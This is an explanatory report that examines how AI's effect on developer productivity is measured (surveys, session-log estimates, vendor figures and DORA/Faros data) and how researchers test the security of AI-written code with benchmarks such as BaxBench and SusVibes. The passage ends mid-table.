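METR's example shows that a single Cadillac task can greatly increase a researcher's speed while adding little value. Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with anything else. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the researcher can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But the value of the week's work has hardly changed if the website hardly matters.

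The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger gap between speed and value, and was more surprised by the differences among the value questions. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say that they would have produced half the value in one month without it, yet the two answers differed noticeably. A reader could therefore report either a 40% or a 100% gain in value from the same people.

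The unit may matter even more. In the JetBrains staff survey that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed, technical employees reported that a coding agent had saved them a median of 10 hours in the past week. Someone who works 40 hours and saves 10 does 50 hours' work, or 1.25 times as much. A threefold speedup over the whole week would mean saving 80 hours, which few people would report. The two surveys covered different people, and JetBrains asked about one tool at a time, so wording may explain only part of the difference. Converting answers to the same unit before comparing them is still worthwhile.

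### Who answered METR's survey, and how consistently

METR's respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mostly through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though its staff and their contacts were much more willing to respond.

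Such a low response rate leaves a lot of room for selection bias. Suppose METR emails 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have tripled their output with AI and 9,000 have gained nothing. If 10% of the first group and 1.1% of the second respond, the overall response rate is about 2%, but about half of the responses come from people who tripled their output. Nobody knows whether people who gained more from AI were in fact that much more likely to respond.

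METR also checked each person's answers for consistency. It gave points for oddities, such as shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%, or a claim that AI sped up work while making it less valuable. It dropped 10 of the original 359 respondents, who had too many points. About a third of respondents had no points, and answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

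These checks can catch careless answers, but not a mistake that most respondents share. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. In the new survey, the median respondent estimated the value gain from AI at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the 1.3 figure is consistent with what developers in its trial believed. But those developers were wrong, so the agreement shows only that the two groups had similar impressions.

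METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group it examined. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff know about the gap found earlier between what developers believed and what was measured, and correct for it. They may also overcorrect, or do work that AI helps with less.

METR found little support for very high estimates. Seven people gave answers of at least 10 times on two or more value questions, and METR reviewed what they had written about their work. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little detail to judge.

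METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of a large productivity gain. Employers receive most of the value of an employee's extra output, some respondents offered more than their entire salary, and a Claude model estimated the salaries. METR suggests that the evidence would be more convincing if researchers actually took away some people's access for a month.

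It also recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the employees at their company, since these observers may judge value more objectively than the employees do. That seems sensible for judging value, but managers see less of how the work gets done and may have chosen the tool themselves.

### What developers count as productivity

Estimates of time saved leave out much of what developers care about. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,989 responses from engineers at the bank BNY, where the main AI tool was GitHub Copilot. Of those who answered, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, or under 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Satisfaction and reported time savings were only weakly correlated (0.34). Nearly 400 people were very satisfied despite reporting savings of half an hour or less a week,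 while more than 100 reported saving over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied.

The highest answer available was "2+ hours per week", so the bank could not have detected savings as large as those at JetBrains. A scale that stops at two hours may also lead people to think that two hours is a lot. BNY's engineers were also using an older kind of tool; the study did not cover agents.

Chen and colleagues interviewed 11 developers and managers at one bank and identified six things the interviewees considered part of productivity: finishing tasks faster and better, solving problems without interrupting colleagues, feeling less frustration and mental strain, writing code that others can easily review, building expertise, and feeling that the code is their own. Ownership is also useful in practice, because a developer who wrote most of a program knows where to look when it fails. Several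 interviewees worried that junior developers would accept code that works and never learn to trace faults themselves. A sample this small, from a single bank, can't show how common these views are, but they help explain how someone can like a tool that saves them little time.

Developers' use of AI also takes up some of their colleagues' time. At JetBrains, 55% of those who answered said they had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. The question about hours saved did not cover this time or changes in mental effort. Among technical employees who used agents, 31% said their mental effort had increased and 51% said it had fallen.

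The reported savings can also include hours of work that nobody would otherwise have done. When JetBrains asked what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of answers included experiments and learning that had "not yet brought tangible value". Employees who used an agent only for coding reported saving a median of 3 hours, compared with 10 for those who also used it for at least two other kinds of work. Using an agent for more kinds of work may save more time, but the larger figure probably also includes more tasks that people took on because they had an agent.

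### Estimating the time saved from a session log

An agent keeps a transcript of each session, with the developer's requests and the agent's actions. Amy Deng of METR used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, which seven of its technical staff had produced in January 2026, to test whether such logs could replace expensive trials. The method has four steps:

1. A language model shortens each transcript by summarizing what the agent did, while keeping the code changes.
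2. A second model, the judge, works out which requests succeeded. It estimates how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. Failed requests, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents count as zero.
3. A program estimates the time the person spent, by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. If they typed in several sessions during the same period, it counts only once.
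4. The total from step 2 is divided by the total from step 3 for each person and day.

Suppose a developer runs three sessions between nine o'clock and noon. The judge estimates that the first would have taken two hours by hand and the second three hours, and counts the failed third session as zero. If the developer typed in nine of the morning's eighteen ten-minute periods, the time spent is 90 minutes and the time savings factor is 300/90, or 3.3. This method counts each period only once, even if all three sessions were running. But if the developer spent the other nine periods reading the agent's code without typing, the true factor is 300/180, or 1.7.

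The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, or it may mean doing more work that is less important.

Deng compared the judge's estimates with 34 human ones and found that they typically agreed within a factor of two or three. The human estimates were also guesses about work without AI, so this tests agreement rather than accuracy. An error of that size can turn a factor of 3 into 1, but the logs can still help distinguish 1 from 10 or 100.

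### Why the log estimate is a soft upper bound

Deng thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower than these factors, partly because the judge tends to overestimate the time saved. It usually estimated longer task times than people did. It also tends to count a task as successful if the user leaves without complaining, and it assesses each session separately, so it can miss that someone started again from scratch. METR's staff specialize in the work they do, and would often have finished it faster than the experienced engineer assumed in the judge's estimates. When Deng asked several of them to estimate their own speedup on the same work, all gave figures below the log estimate.

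Cadillac tasks inflate the factors further. Deng checked eight of one staff member's pull requests and found that three and a half of them would not have existed without AI. Those made up about 47% of the hours that all eight were estimated to take by hand. If that work was worth nothing, a measured factor of 4 would mean only about 4 × 0.53 = 2.1 times as much useful work. The work was presumably worth something, so the right figure would be higher.

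The logs also omit time spent working without an agent. If a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings, they do 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup factor of 2.5. Deng calls the bound "soft" because other errors could make the estimate too low. For example, someone might gain even more from AI in work that Claude Code doesn't record, though Deng doubts this applied to METR's staff.

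### Applying the method to OpenAI's Codex project

Outsiders rarely have access to transcripts, but they can read finished code. Epoch AI, a research organization, adapted METR's method to the public repository of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the median estimate. The dataset contained 7,524 pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026, and Epoch AI focused on 41 core contributors.

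The repository doesn't show how long anyone worked, so Epoch AI could not calculate a time savings factor. Instead, it divided each pull request's estimated hours evenly among the days its author committed code to it, then looked for days with more work than one person could do by hand.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | 12 or more estimated hours | 24 or more estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
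| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI's headline result is a rise from 2% to 8% in a year, but the 2% figure covers only two days. The share was about 1% for the rest of 2025 and then rose sharply. The change is also clear at the 12-hour threshold, so the result is less likely to depend on the choice of threshold.

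The absolute number of hours is much less certain. The three models produced broadly similar rankings of pull requests by size, but for a typical one, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. One model might estimate 25 hours of work for a day that another estimates at 10. Someone who works on a change for a week but commits it all on Friday will also appear to have done a week's work in a day. Epoch AI has no record of true working hours to test for this. It treats its estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built things differently.

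### From conversations to a whole economy

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Tamkin and McCrory, 2025) applied a similar method to 100,000 Claude.ai conversations covering all kinds of work. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user spent. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The estimates don't include all the time spent checking and correcting the results after the conversation.

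In one test, Claude estimated how long 1,000 software tasks had taken from only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, so it was almost as good as developers at telling long tasks from short ones. But it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and the test did not cover its estimates of the time people spend with AI.

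To get from tasks to the economy, Tamkin and McCrory used *Hulten's theorem*. It states that in a competitive economy without distortions, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total productivity by that gain multiplied by the value of the activity's output relative to GDP. For tasks that people do, they used each task's share of all wages as its weight when calculating output per worker:

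change in log output per worker ≈ sum of (share of wages × ln(time without AI / time with AI)).

METR (2026) reduces Tamkin and McCrory's calculation to two numbers. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages, and those tasks become five times as fast, so the gain is 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. Spread over ten years, this is close to the published figure of 1.8% a year. Tamkin and McCrory assume that the whole economy adopts AI within that time but that the models never improve, and they call the result an exercise rather than a prediction.

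The theorem is an approximation for small changes, and a fivefold speedup is large. Cunningham and Whitfill explain that using the logarithm means assuming an elasticity of 1, the neutral case. If people kept their old mix of tasks, Amdahl's law would give 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5), a gain of only about 10%.

The estimate could also be far too high if, as METR objects, people mostly use Claude for the work it speeds up most. Tamkin and McCrory take their categories of work from O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. Suppose one category covers all the documents an office worker prepares, which take ten hours a week. Nine of those hours go to contracts, where Claude is no help, and one goes to routine letters, which Claude makes five times as fast to write. With AI, the worker still spends ten hours a week on documents but writes far more letters. The logs contain only the letters,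 so they show a fivefold speedup, but the original ten hours of work would still take 9.2 hours with AI.

If all of the 11% were like this, the formula would give 0.11 × ln(10/9.2), or about 0.9%, plus the value of the extra letters. METR has no data on how far people shift in this way, so it can't offer a better estimate, but its objection shows that a true fivefold speedup in the logs is compatible with almost no gain overall. Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that people probably choose the tasks where Claude helps most, which would raise their estimate. They also assigned no gain to tasks missing from their sample, which would lower it.

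In January, Anthropic (2026) revised the estimate to allow for tasks on which Claude fails. Multiplying each time saving by the task's success rate reduced the annual gain from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 for conversations on Claude.ai and 1.0 for use through Claude's programming interface. The calculation still treats each O*NET category as uniform, so METR's objection also applies to the new figures.

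### Following one group over time

Surveys and logs are more useful for tracking how the gain changes than for measuring its size at a given time. If a judge always estimates that work would take twice as long by hand as it really would, a true rise in speedup from 1.5 to 3 times will appear as a rise from 3 to 6. Both estimates are too high, but the doubling is correct. The same applies to people who consistently exaggerate by the same factor.

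The log estimate can only track changes over time if its bias stays the same. Suppose a team's useful output with AI is double what it would be without AI throughout a year, but worthless Cadillac tasks rise from 20% to 50% of the estimated hours its work would take by hand. The log estimate will rise from 2/0.8 = 2.5 to 2/0.5 = 4, even though the team's useful output hasn't changed. Researchers can check for this by regularly asking people which of their recent tasks they would have done without AI. They also need to keep the wording and the judge the same, or run the old and new judges on the same sessions before switching.

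Epoch AI used the same three models for every quarter, which makes its trend more believable than its absolute levels. But the number of days with contributions rose about eightfold, so newer contributors may account for some of the change. METR's figures for 2025 to 2027 all come from a single survey, so they reflect what people remembered and expected. Someone who thinks AI has improved will naturally recall a smaller gain from the year before.

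Following the same people over time would help with both problems. Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. In that survey, 86% reported gains in speed and 69% in quality, but these shares don't show how large the gains were. If Anthropic repeated the survey with the same users, it could see whether those who report growing gains have also changed what they use Claude for. METR hopes to survey its respondents again. In March 2027, it could compare their answers with the 2.5 times they forecast for that month. It could also ask them to recall March 2026 and see whether they still answer 2 times.

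## Checking productivity figures published by vendors

Managers deciding whether to buy a coding tool often have to rely on figures from companies that sell such tools, or that sell software for measuring developers' work. These figures tend to cover newer tools than academic studies do, but they often leave out what a reader needs to interpret them. Six questions help to find the gaps:

1. What did the company count? Lines of code, merged pull requests, reported hours and finished features can all change by different amounts.
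2. What did it compare the number with? It could be the same people earlier, other people now, an older tool or nothing at all.
3. Whom does the figure cover? A company's customers, or the keenest users among them, may differ from other developers.
4. What period does it cover, and which AI models were available then?
5. Who paid for the work, and what do they sell?
6. Can outsiders see the data, or at least the method and the exact survey question?

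In a June blog post, Microsoft (2026) stated that its AI code review covers 90% of its pull requests and speeds up their completion by more than 10%. Microsoft doesn't say whether it compared them with the same teams' earlier pull requests or with those that get no AI review, which may be unusual. It also gives no dates or data, and it sells the tools. It adds that 88% of its developers report completing more tasks, but that would be true even if each of them completed only 1% more. The post is evidence that Microsoft uses AI review for most of its pull requests, but it doesn't establish how much time the review saves.

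### Comparing heavy users with non-users

Vendors often present the gap between a tool's heavy users and non-users as the tool's effect, which ignores the selection effect described earlier. Suppose a firm's heavy users merged 8 pull requests a week before they got the tool and 9 afterwards, while non-users stayed at 5. The gap afterwards is 4 pull requests a week, but it was already 3 before the heavy users got the tool.

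| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 8 | 9 | +12.5% |
| Non-users | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| Heavy users' lead | 60% | 80% | |

Heavy users merged 60% more than the others before they had the tool and 80% more afterward, so someone who looks only at the "after" column can truthfully report the 80% difference. Compared with their own past, heavy users gained 12.5% and the others gained nothing.

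DX, which sells software for tracking developers' productivity, has published this kind of comparison. "Daily AI users ship 60% more PRs than non-users" is a heading in DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report*. Reock, in *AI-assisted engineering*, the company's next quarterly report, gave these medians for pull requests merged per week:

| AI use | Previous report | Latest report | Change |
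|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2.2 | 2.4 | +9% |
| Weekly | 1.7 | 1.9 | +12% |
| Monthly | 1.5 | 1.6 | +7% |
| None | 1.2 | 1.5 | +25% |

Daily users again merged 60% more pull requests than non-users, but non-users' output had grown faster. That faster growth doesn't show that AI held daily users back, because DX had enlarged its sample by more than 40% and developers can change groups between reports. The non-users may also be using AI. In DX's survey, people with no recorded AI use reported saving 3.34 hours a week with it, probably through personal accounts, compared with 4.72 hours for daily users.

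DX's own study of companies over time found a much smaller gain. Noda's *AI and engineering velocity* reports that across more than 400 companies, AI use rose by 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, while median pull request output rose by 7.76%. The mean gain was 13.1%, which DX's *New data* attributes to a few outliers. An earlier version of the study covered 40 companies and found a gain of 9.97%, according to AI Productivity's *Study*. DX has since updated its article on that result and added a note about the change, but the title is still *AI productivity gains are 10 percent, not 10x*.

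The 7.76% is more useful than the 60%, but it doesn't measure the effect of going from no AI to full use. Suppose the 65% rise means the share of developers using AI went from 50% to 82.5%. If the new users accounted for the whole gain, each gained about 7.76% / 0.325 = 24%. The study also has no comparison group, so hiring or reorganization could have moved the figure either way. Outsiders can't recalculate it, because DX's measure of pull request output is proprietary.

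### Why the share of code is not productivity

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers review the code, but it is unclear whether a line still counts as AI-generated after an engineer rewrites it.

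Even an exact share doesn't reveal how much more a team produces. Suppose a team wrote 1,000 lines a week before it had AI. All of these outcomes give a share of 75%:

- AI writes 750 lines and people write 250, so the total hasn't changed.
- People still write 1,000 lines and AI adds 3,000, so the total is four times as high.
- AI writes 1,500 lines and people write 500, but the team delivers the same features as before and now has twice as much new code to maintain.

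The share doesn't show how long the work took, either. Engineers could save time on typing and then spend all of it checking what the AI wrote.

Pichai also claimed that Google completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier, according to *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated*, an article on DevOps.com. That is closer to a productivity measure, but it covers one project that the company chose to talk about. Google's engineers were already using AI a year earlier, so the figure doesn't compare working with AI to working without it. Semafor called such claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

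The reported share of code generated by AI can vary a great deal with the definition and dates used. DX counts code that AI generated and the team merged without major human rewrites, and it estimates the share by asking developers. Reock's report for the first quarter of 2026 put it at 27.4%, while DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) gives 34% for the same quarter and 52.7% for the next. The 27.4% and 34% figures don't necessarily conflict, because Reock's data ran from mid-October to February 1 and so came mostly from the previous quarter, for which DX gives 24%.

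A similar problem affects shares of pull requests. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that one in three pull requests on GitHub "now involves an agent". Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests at the companies it tracks. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, counts only pull requests that an agent writes and submits without a person starting the process. Microsoft's wording is much broader and could include pull requests that an agent only reviewed. GitHub also hosts many personal and public projects, while Faros AI's data come from companies.

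The share of code written with AI becomes even less informative once employers reward it. Meta set a 2026 goal for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit, according to the DevOps.com article. Google has tied AI use to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Engineers can meet such a goal by asking an agent for small edits they could make faster by hand.

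### How one small task became a general claim

The best-known figure in this field comes from Peng and colleagues' 2022 trial, in which freelancers using Copilot took 55.8% less time on average to write one small web server. GitHub later advertised that developers with Copilot are up to 55% more productive at writing code. By the time Houck and colleagues warned managers about the figure, the popular version was that AI makes coding up to 56% faster.

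The slogan leaves out the task, the use of freelancers and the wide margin of error. "Up to" also makes an average look like a maximum. The Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast, but being 55% more productive means working 1.55 times as fast. The slogan therefore understates the result for the original task, but it also applies that result to far more kinds of work than the trial tested.

A Microsoft figure lost its qualifications in the same way. The Verge Today's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code is now written* reports that in 2025 the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated that "maybe 20 to 30 percent" of the code in some of its projects was probably written by software. A later Miami Herald article states that Microsoft "writes up to 30% of its code" with generative AI. Nadella was also describing code already in those projects, whereas Google's 75% refers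 to new code, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company relies more on AI. Anyone using such a figure should find the original statement and check whether it covers the same people, work and unit.

### Accepted suggestions and hours saved

Vendors of coding tools often report the *acceptance rate*, the share of AI suggestions that developers keep. This rate can rise while a tool becomes less useful. Suppose a tool makes 100 suggestions a day and a developer accepts 30. After an update, it makes only the 40 suggestions with the highest confidence scores, and the developer accepts 24. The acceptance rate has doubled from 30% to 60%, but the developer is using fewer suggestions.

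On the July call, Microsoft said that developers using its own coding model in Copilot had "higher code acceptance rates", without giving the rates or naming the model it used for comparison. Faros reports that acceptance rose from 20% in its previous dataset to 60%, but says much of the increase came from agents that apply their changes directly. Developers who let an agent edit ten files don't approve each line as they would with autocomplete. The two datasets also cover different sets of companies.

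Hours saved are easier to interpret, but vendors usually get them from surveys. Atlassian, which makes Jira and a coding agent called Rovo Dev, surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in 2025 and reported that 68% of developers saved more than ten hours a week with AI. In its 2026 survey, the share saving at least ten hours was 25% according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), or 26% according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

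Such a large fall in time saved would be odd while the tools were improving. In the same 2026 survey, 87% agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster. Some of the saved time may go into checking, since 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. But Atlassian surveyed only about 1,100 professionals and 400 leaders this time, and a different mix of people could also have changed the answers.

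Atlassian's 2025 result looks more doubtful than its 2026 one. If 68% of developers saved more than ten hours, the average saving was at least 6.8 hours, even if everyone else saved nothing. DX reported an average of 3.6 hours in late 2025 and 3.9 in its next report. The 2026 result implies an average of at least 2.5 hours, which is compatible with DX's figures.

News coverage can add errors. InfoQ reports that 28% of developers noticed clearly less friction than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72% experienced more friction. These figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who noticed little or no change.

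### What DORA and Faros measured

DORA, a research program at Google Cloud, runs one of the most widely cited surveys of software teams. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that 90% of respondents used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had increased their productivity. In *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, Harvey and DeBellis (2025) summarized the findings by saying that AI amplifies what is already there, so strong teams improve and struggling teams have more trouble.

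DORA reported how outcomes differed with the amount of AI people used in standard deviations, which readers can't convert into hours or features. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the effects were relative and "not a huge improvement". Respondents described both their AI use and their results, so someone enthusiastic about AI may rate both highly. Harvey (2025) added in *DORA 2025* that AI often increases the amount of work delivered but reduces stability.

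Faros argues that surveys like this miss problems that appear after the code is written. It analyzed about two years of records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams and compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Epics completed per developer | +66% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
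| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per pull request | More than tripled |
| Median review time | About 5 times as long |
| Lines deleted relative to lines added | 9.6 times as high |

Comparing teams with their own past avoids the heavy-user mistake, but AI use rose over these two years, so the quarters of highest use mostly came later. The comparison therefore counts anything else that changed in the meantime as an effect of AI. If bugs in a growing product would have risen 20% a year anyway, comparing quarters 18 months apart would show a 31% increase even if AI had no effect. Chen and Stratton, who had a comparison group, ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished work, far below the 66% Faros reported for epics.

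Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't tell how many others it examined and found unchanged. The change in bug rates also depends on the denominator. If bugs per developer rose by 54% and epics per developer by 66%, bugs per epic fell by roughly 7%. Bugs per task rose by about 15%. The increase in incidents is more worrying because Faros measured it per pull request.

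Faros acknowledges that its data can't explain the large rise in deleted code. Developers may keep replacing poor AI-written code, or they may finally have time to clean up old systems. Faros is less careful about pull requests. Its 2025 report found a 98% increase in merges, a figure some online summaries wrongly credit to DORA. The company thinks a review bottleneck is the most likely reason for the drop to 16% in its later report, even though it warns that the two reports cover different samples and don't support precise comparisons over time.

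DORA thinks good engineering practices protect a team, but Faros found the same decline in quality at companies with strong practices. Faros' records are better evidence on review times and incidents than people's impressions, but without a comparison group they don't show how much of the decline AI caused.

A study's length can also skew its results in either direction. DORA's May 2026 report on returns from AI describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). The open-source projects that adopted Cursor instead had an early gain that disappeared by the third month.

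### Who benefits from the result

Companies that sell coding tools benefit when reported productivity gains are large, while companies that sell measurement or review software benefit when customers worry about quality or can't tell whether AI is helping. GitKraken, which sells a product for measuring engineering teams, writes in its *State of AI* (2026), "Everyone feels faster. Almost nobody can prove it". Jellyfish's *The State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026) says that most teams don't yet know whether their AI spending is paying off. Both reports may be right, but pessimistic figures need the same checks as optimistic ones.

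Shared ownership can make two figures look more independent than they are. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that 93% of developers use AI tools and that AI writes nearly 30% of code, which matches DX's results. Atlassian agreed to buy DX in 2025, so the match does not independently confirm those results.

Company records are still often the only large source of data on new tools. Demirer and colleagues relied on Microsoft's usage records, and Chen and Stratton on Jellyfish's. These studies are more convincing than most vendor reports because the researchers described their methods, built comparison groups and published results that showed little or no gain. A vendor could do the same, and DX's study of companies over time does some of this.

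Companies that use the tools also publish productivity figures. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its quality controls. A monthly total can rise because a company has hired more people, so the change per developer would be more useful. Even that can overstate AI's effect. Output per developer doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, but they attributed only part of the increase to AI.

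## Testing AI-written code for security flaws under controlled conditions

Productivity figures don't distinguish secure code from code that attackers can exploit, so researchers have to test security separately. They can give AI models coding tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make and examine the code for flaws, or have people do the same task with and without AI and compare the results.

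Testing models is cheap, and researchers can repeat it within days of a new release. But it only shows what happens when someone uses the code unchanged. Experiments with people are small and slow, but they also show whether participants notice the AI's mistakes or trust it so much that they stop looking, and how often people make such mistakes without AI.

### How researchers detect flaws

*Static analysis*, which automatically inspects code for suspicious patterns without running it, can cover hundreds of thousands of programs. A scanner would probably flag the order search that pastes a customer's text into a database query, but it might also flag a harmless program that pastes in a word from a fixed list. It can miss flaws that have no recognizable pattern. For example, if a program never checks who owns an order, customer 4127 can read customer 4128's orders by changing a number in the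 web address, even though every line of the code may look normal.

False alarms also distort comparisons. Suppose 50 of 1,000 human-written programs and 100 of 1,000 AI-written programs have a real flaw. A scanner that catches 80% of the flawed programs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 135 of the human-written programs (40 + 95) and 170 of the AI-written ones (80 + 90). The AI's flaw rate would then look only 26% higher, although it is actually twice as high.

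Researchers can instead attack the finished program while it runs, for example by typing `' OR '1'='1` into the search box and checking whether other customers' orders come back. If they do, the flaw is real, but if they don't, a slightly different attack may still work. This kind of test therefore tends to make code look safer than it is.

Expert reviewers can find missing checks and judge how much a flaw matters. But they are slow, they sometimes disagree, and knowing which programs AI wrote may affect their judgment.

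AI agents often seem to leave security checks out of their code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which three agents built a family web app and a racing game. Every version of the game required a login for ordinary requests but not for the live connection between player and server. Of 30 pull requests, 26 contained at least one flaw. DryRun Security ran the test and sells the AI reviewer that judged the code. No people built the same apps for comparison.

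### The early experiments

In the best-known early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs and collected 1,689 completions. They judged about 40% of the completions vulnerable, using static analysis and their own inspection. They chose programs that invite well-known weaknesses, so the 40% figure is not an estimate for all code written with Copilot. For example, if a tenth of ordinary tasks carried that much risk and the rest carried none, the overall rate would be 4%.

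Two experiments with human participants followed in 2022. Perry and colleagues, in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people short security-related tasks, such as encrypting text and querying a database. Those with an assistant built on an early OpenAI model wrote less secure code on most of the tasks than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, half of them with AI suggestions. The AI group produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than about 10% higher than the control group's.

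The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Encrypting text safely requires knowing which method and settings to use, and an assistant that offers an outdated method can mislead someone who would otherwise have read the documentation. The shopping list required careful handling of memory, which students often get wrong on their own. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because Sandoval and colleagues tested only whether AI made the code much worse. They ruled out a large increase in security flaws on one task but did not show that AI did no harm.

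Both experiments used tools far weaker than today's agents. Since 2025, experiments with people have mostly measured speed, learning or ease of maintenance, and none appears to have repeated the security comparison with professional developers and 2026 agents. Security evidence about current tools comes almost entirely from tests of the models without human users.

### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has tested more than 100 models on short tasks that each have a safe and an unsafe solution. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) reports that Veracode found flaws in 45% of the samples in 2025, and that newer and larger models did no better. In Veracode's October 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models passed about 70% of the tasks, while most other models had hardly improved.

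Veracode chose its tasks for their risk, as Pearce and colleagues did for their 40% figure, so 45% isn't the share of all AI-written code with a flaw. Veracode also relies on static analysis. The test is more useful for comparing models over time, but the testing rounds don't cover the models most developers use now.

### Requiring code to be both working and secure

Newer tests check that code works as well as whether it is secure, because a program that does nothing would pass a test of security alone. In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the server side of web applications, checked that each one worked, and then attacked it. Their attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. The test has 392 tasks, covering 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, according to LogicStar's *Introducing BaxBench*.

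BaxBench programs start from nothing, whereas agents usually work on existing code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a test called SusVibes from real repairs to open-source Python projects:

1. They found a change that had fixed a vulnerability and went back to the version just before it.
2. They removed the vulnerable feature.
3. They asked an agent to write the feature again, from a description that didn't mention security.
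4. They ran the project's ordinary tests, then the security tests that developers had added with the fix.

The average project had about 236,000 lines of code, and the feature with its fix took 175 lines. Some of the developers' security tests would have rejected a safe program just because it worked differently from the original fix, so the researchers checked every test by hand and revised the ones with this problem.

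The best agent Zhao and colleagues tested, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. They kept only tasks where the original human-written code had failed the security tests, so the score can't show whether agents write less secure code than people.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for developers, now runs a version of SusVibes on new models. The highest score the company has published is for Claude Fable 5.1, which wrote working code for 87.2% of the tasks and working, secure code for 37.4% (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*). *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra, and gives Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9%, about one task lower. Each agent tries each of the 200 tasks once, so a 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, and the order of the two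 models could easily be due to chance.

The ranking also depends on how Endor Labs treats answers that models remember from training. The fixes are public, so models have probably seen many of them. Endor Labs uses software to flag suspicious solutions and an AI model to judge them, then counts confirmed copies as failures. This rule lowers Claude Opus 5's score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Without it, Opus 5 would rank above Fable 5.1, which would score 41.3%.

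### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work and 12 both work and are secure. Its score is 12% if the denominator is all the programs and 20% if it is only the working ones. The 12% measures how often the model succeeds at both. The 20% is more useful to someone looking at code that has just passed its ordinary tests, because it means four in five such programs are insecure.

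Published claims about whether agents are getting safer often depend on this choice:

| | Claude 4 Sonnet, 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
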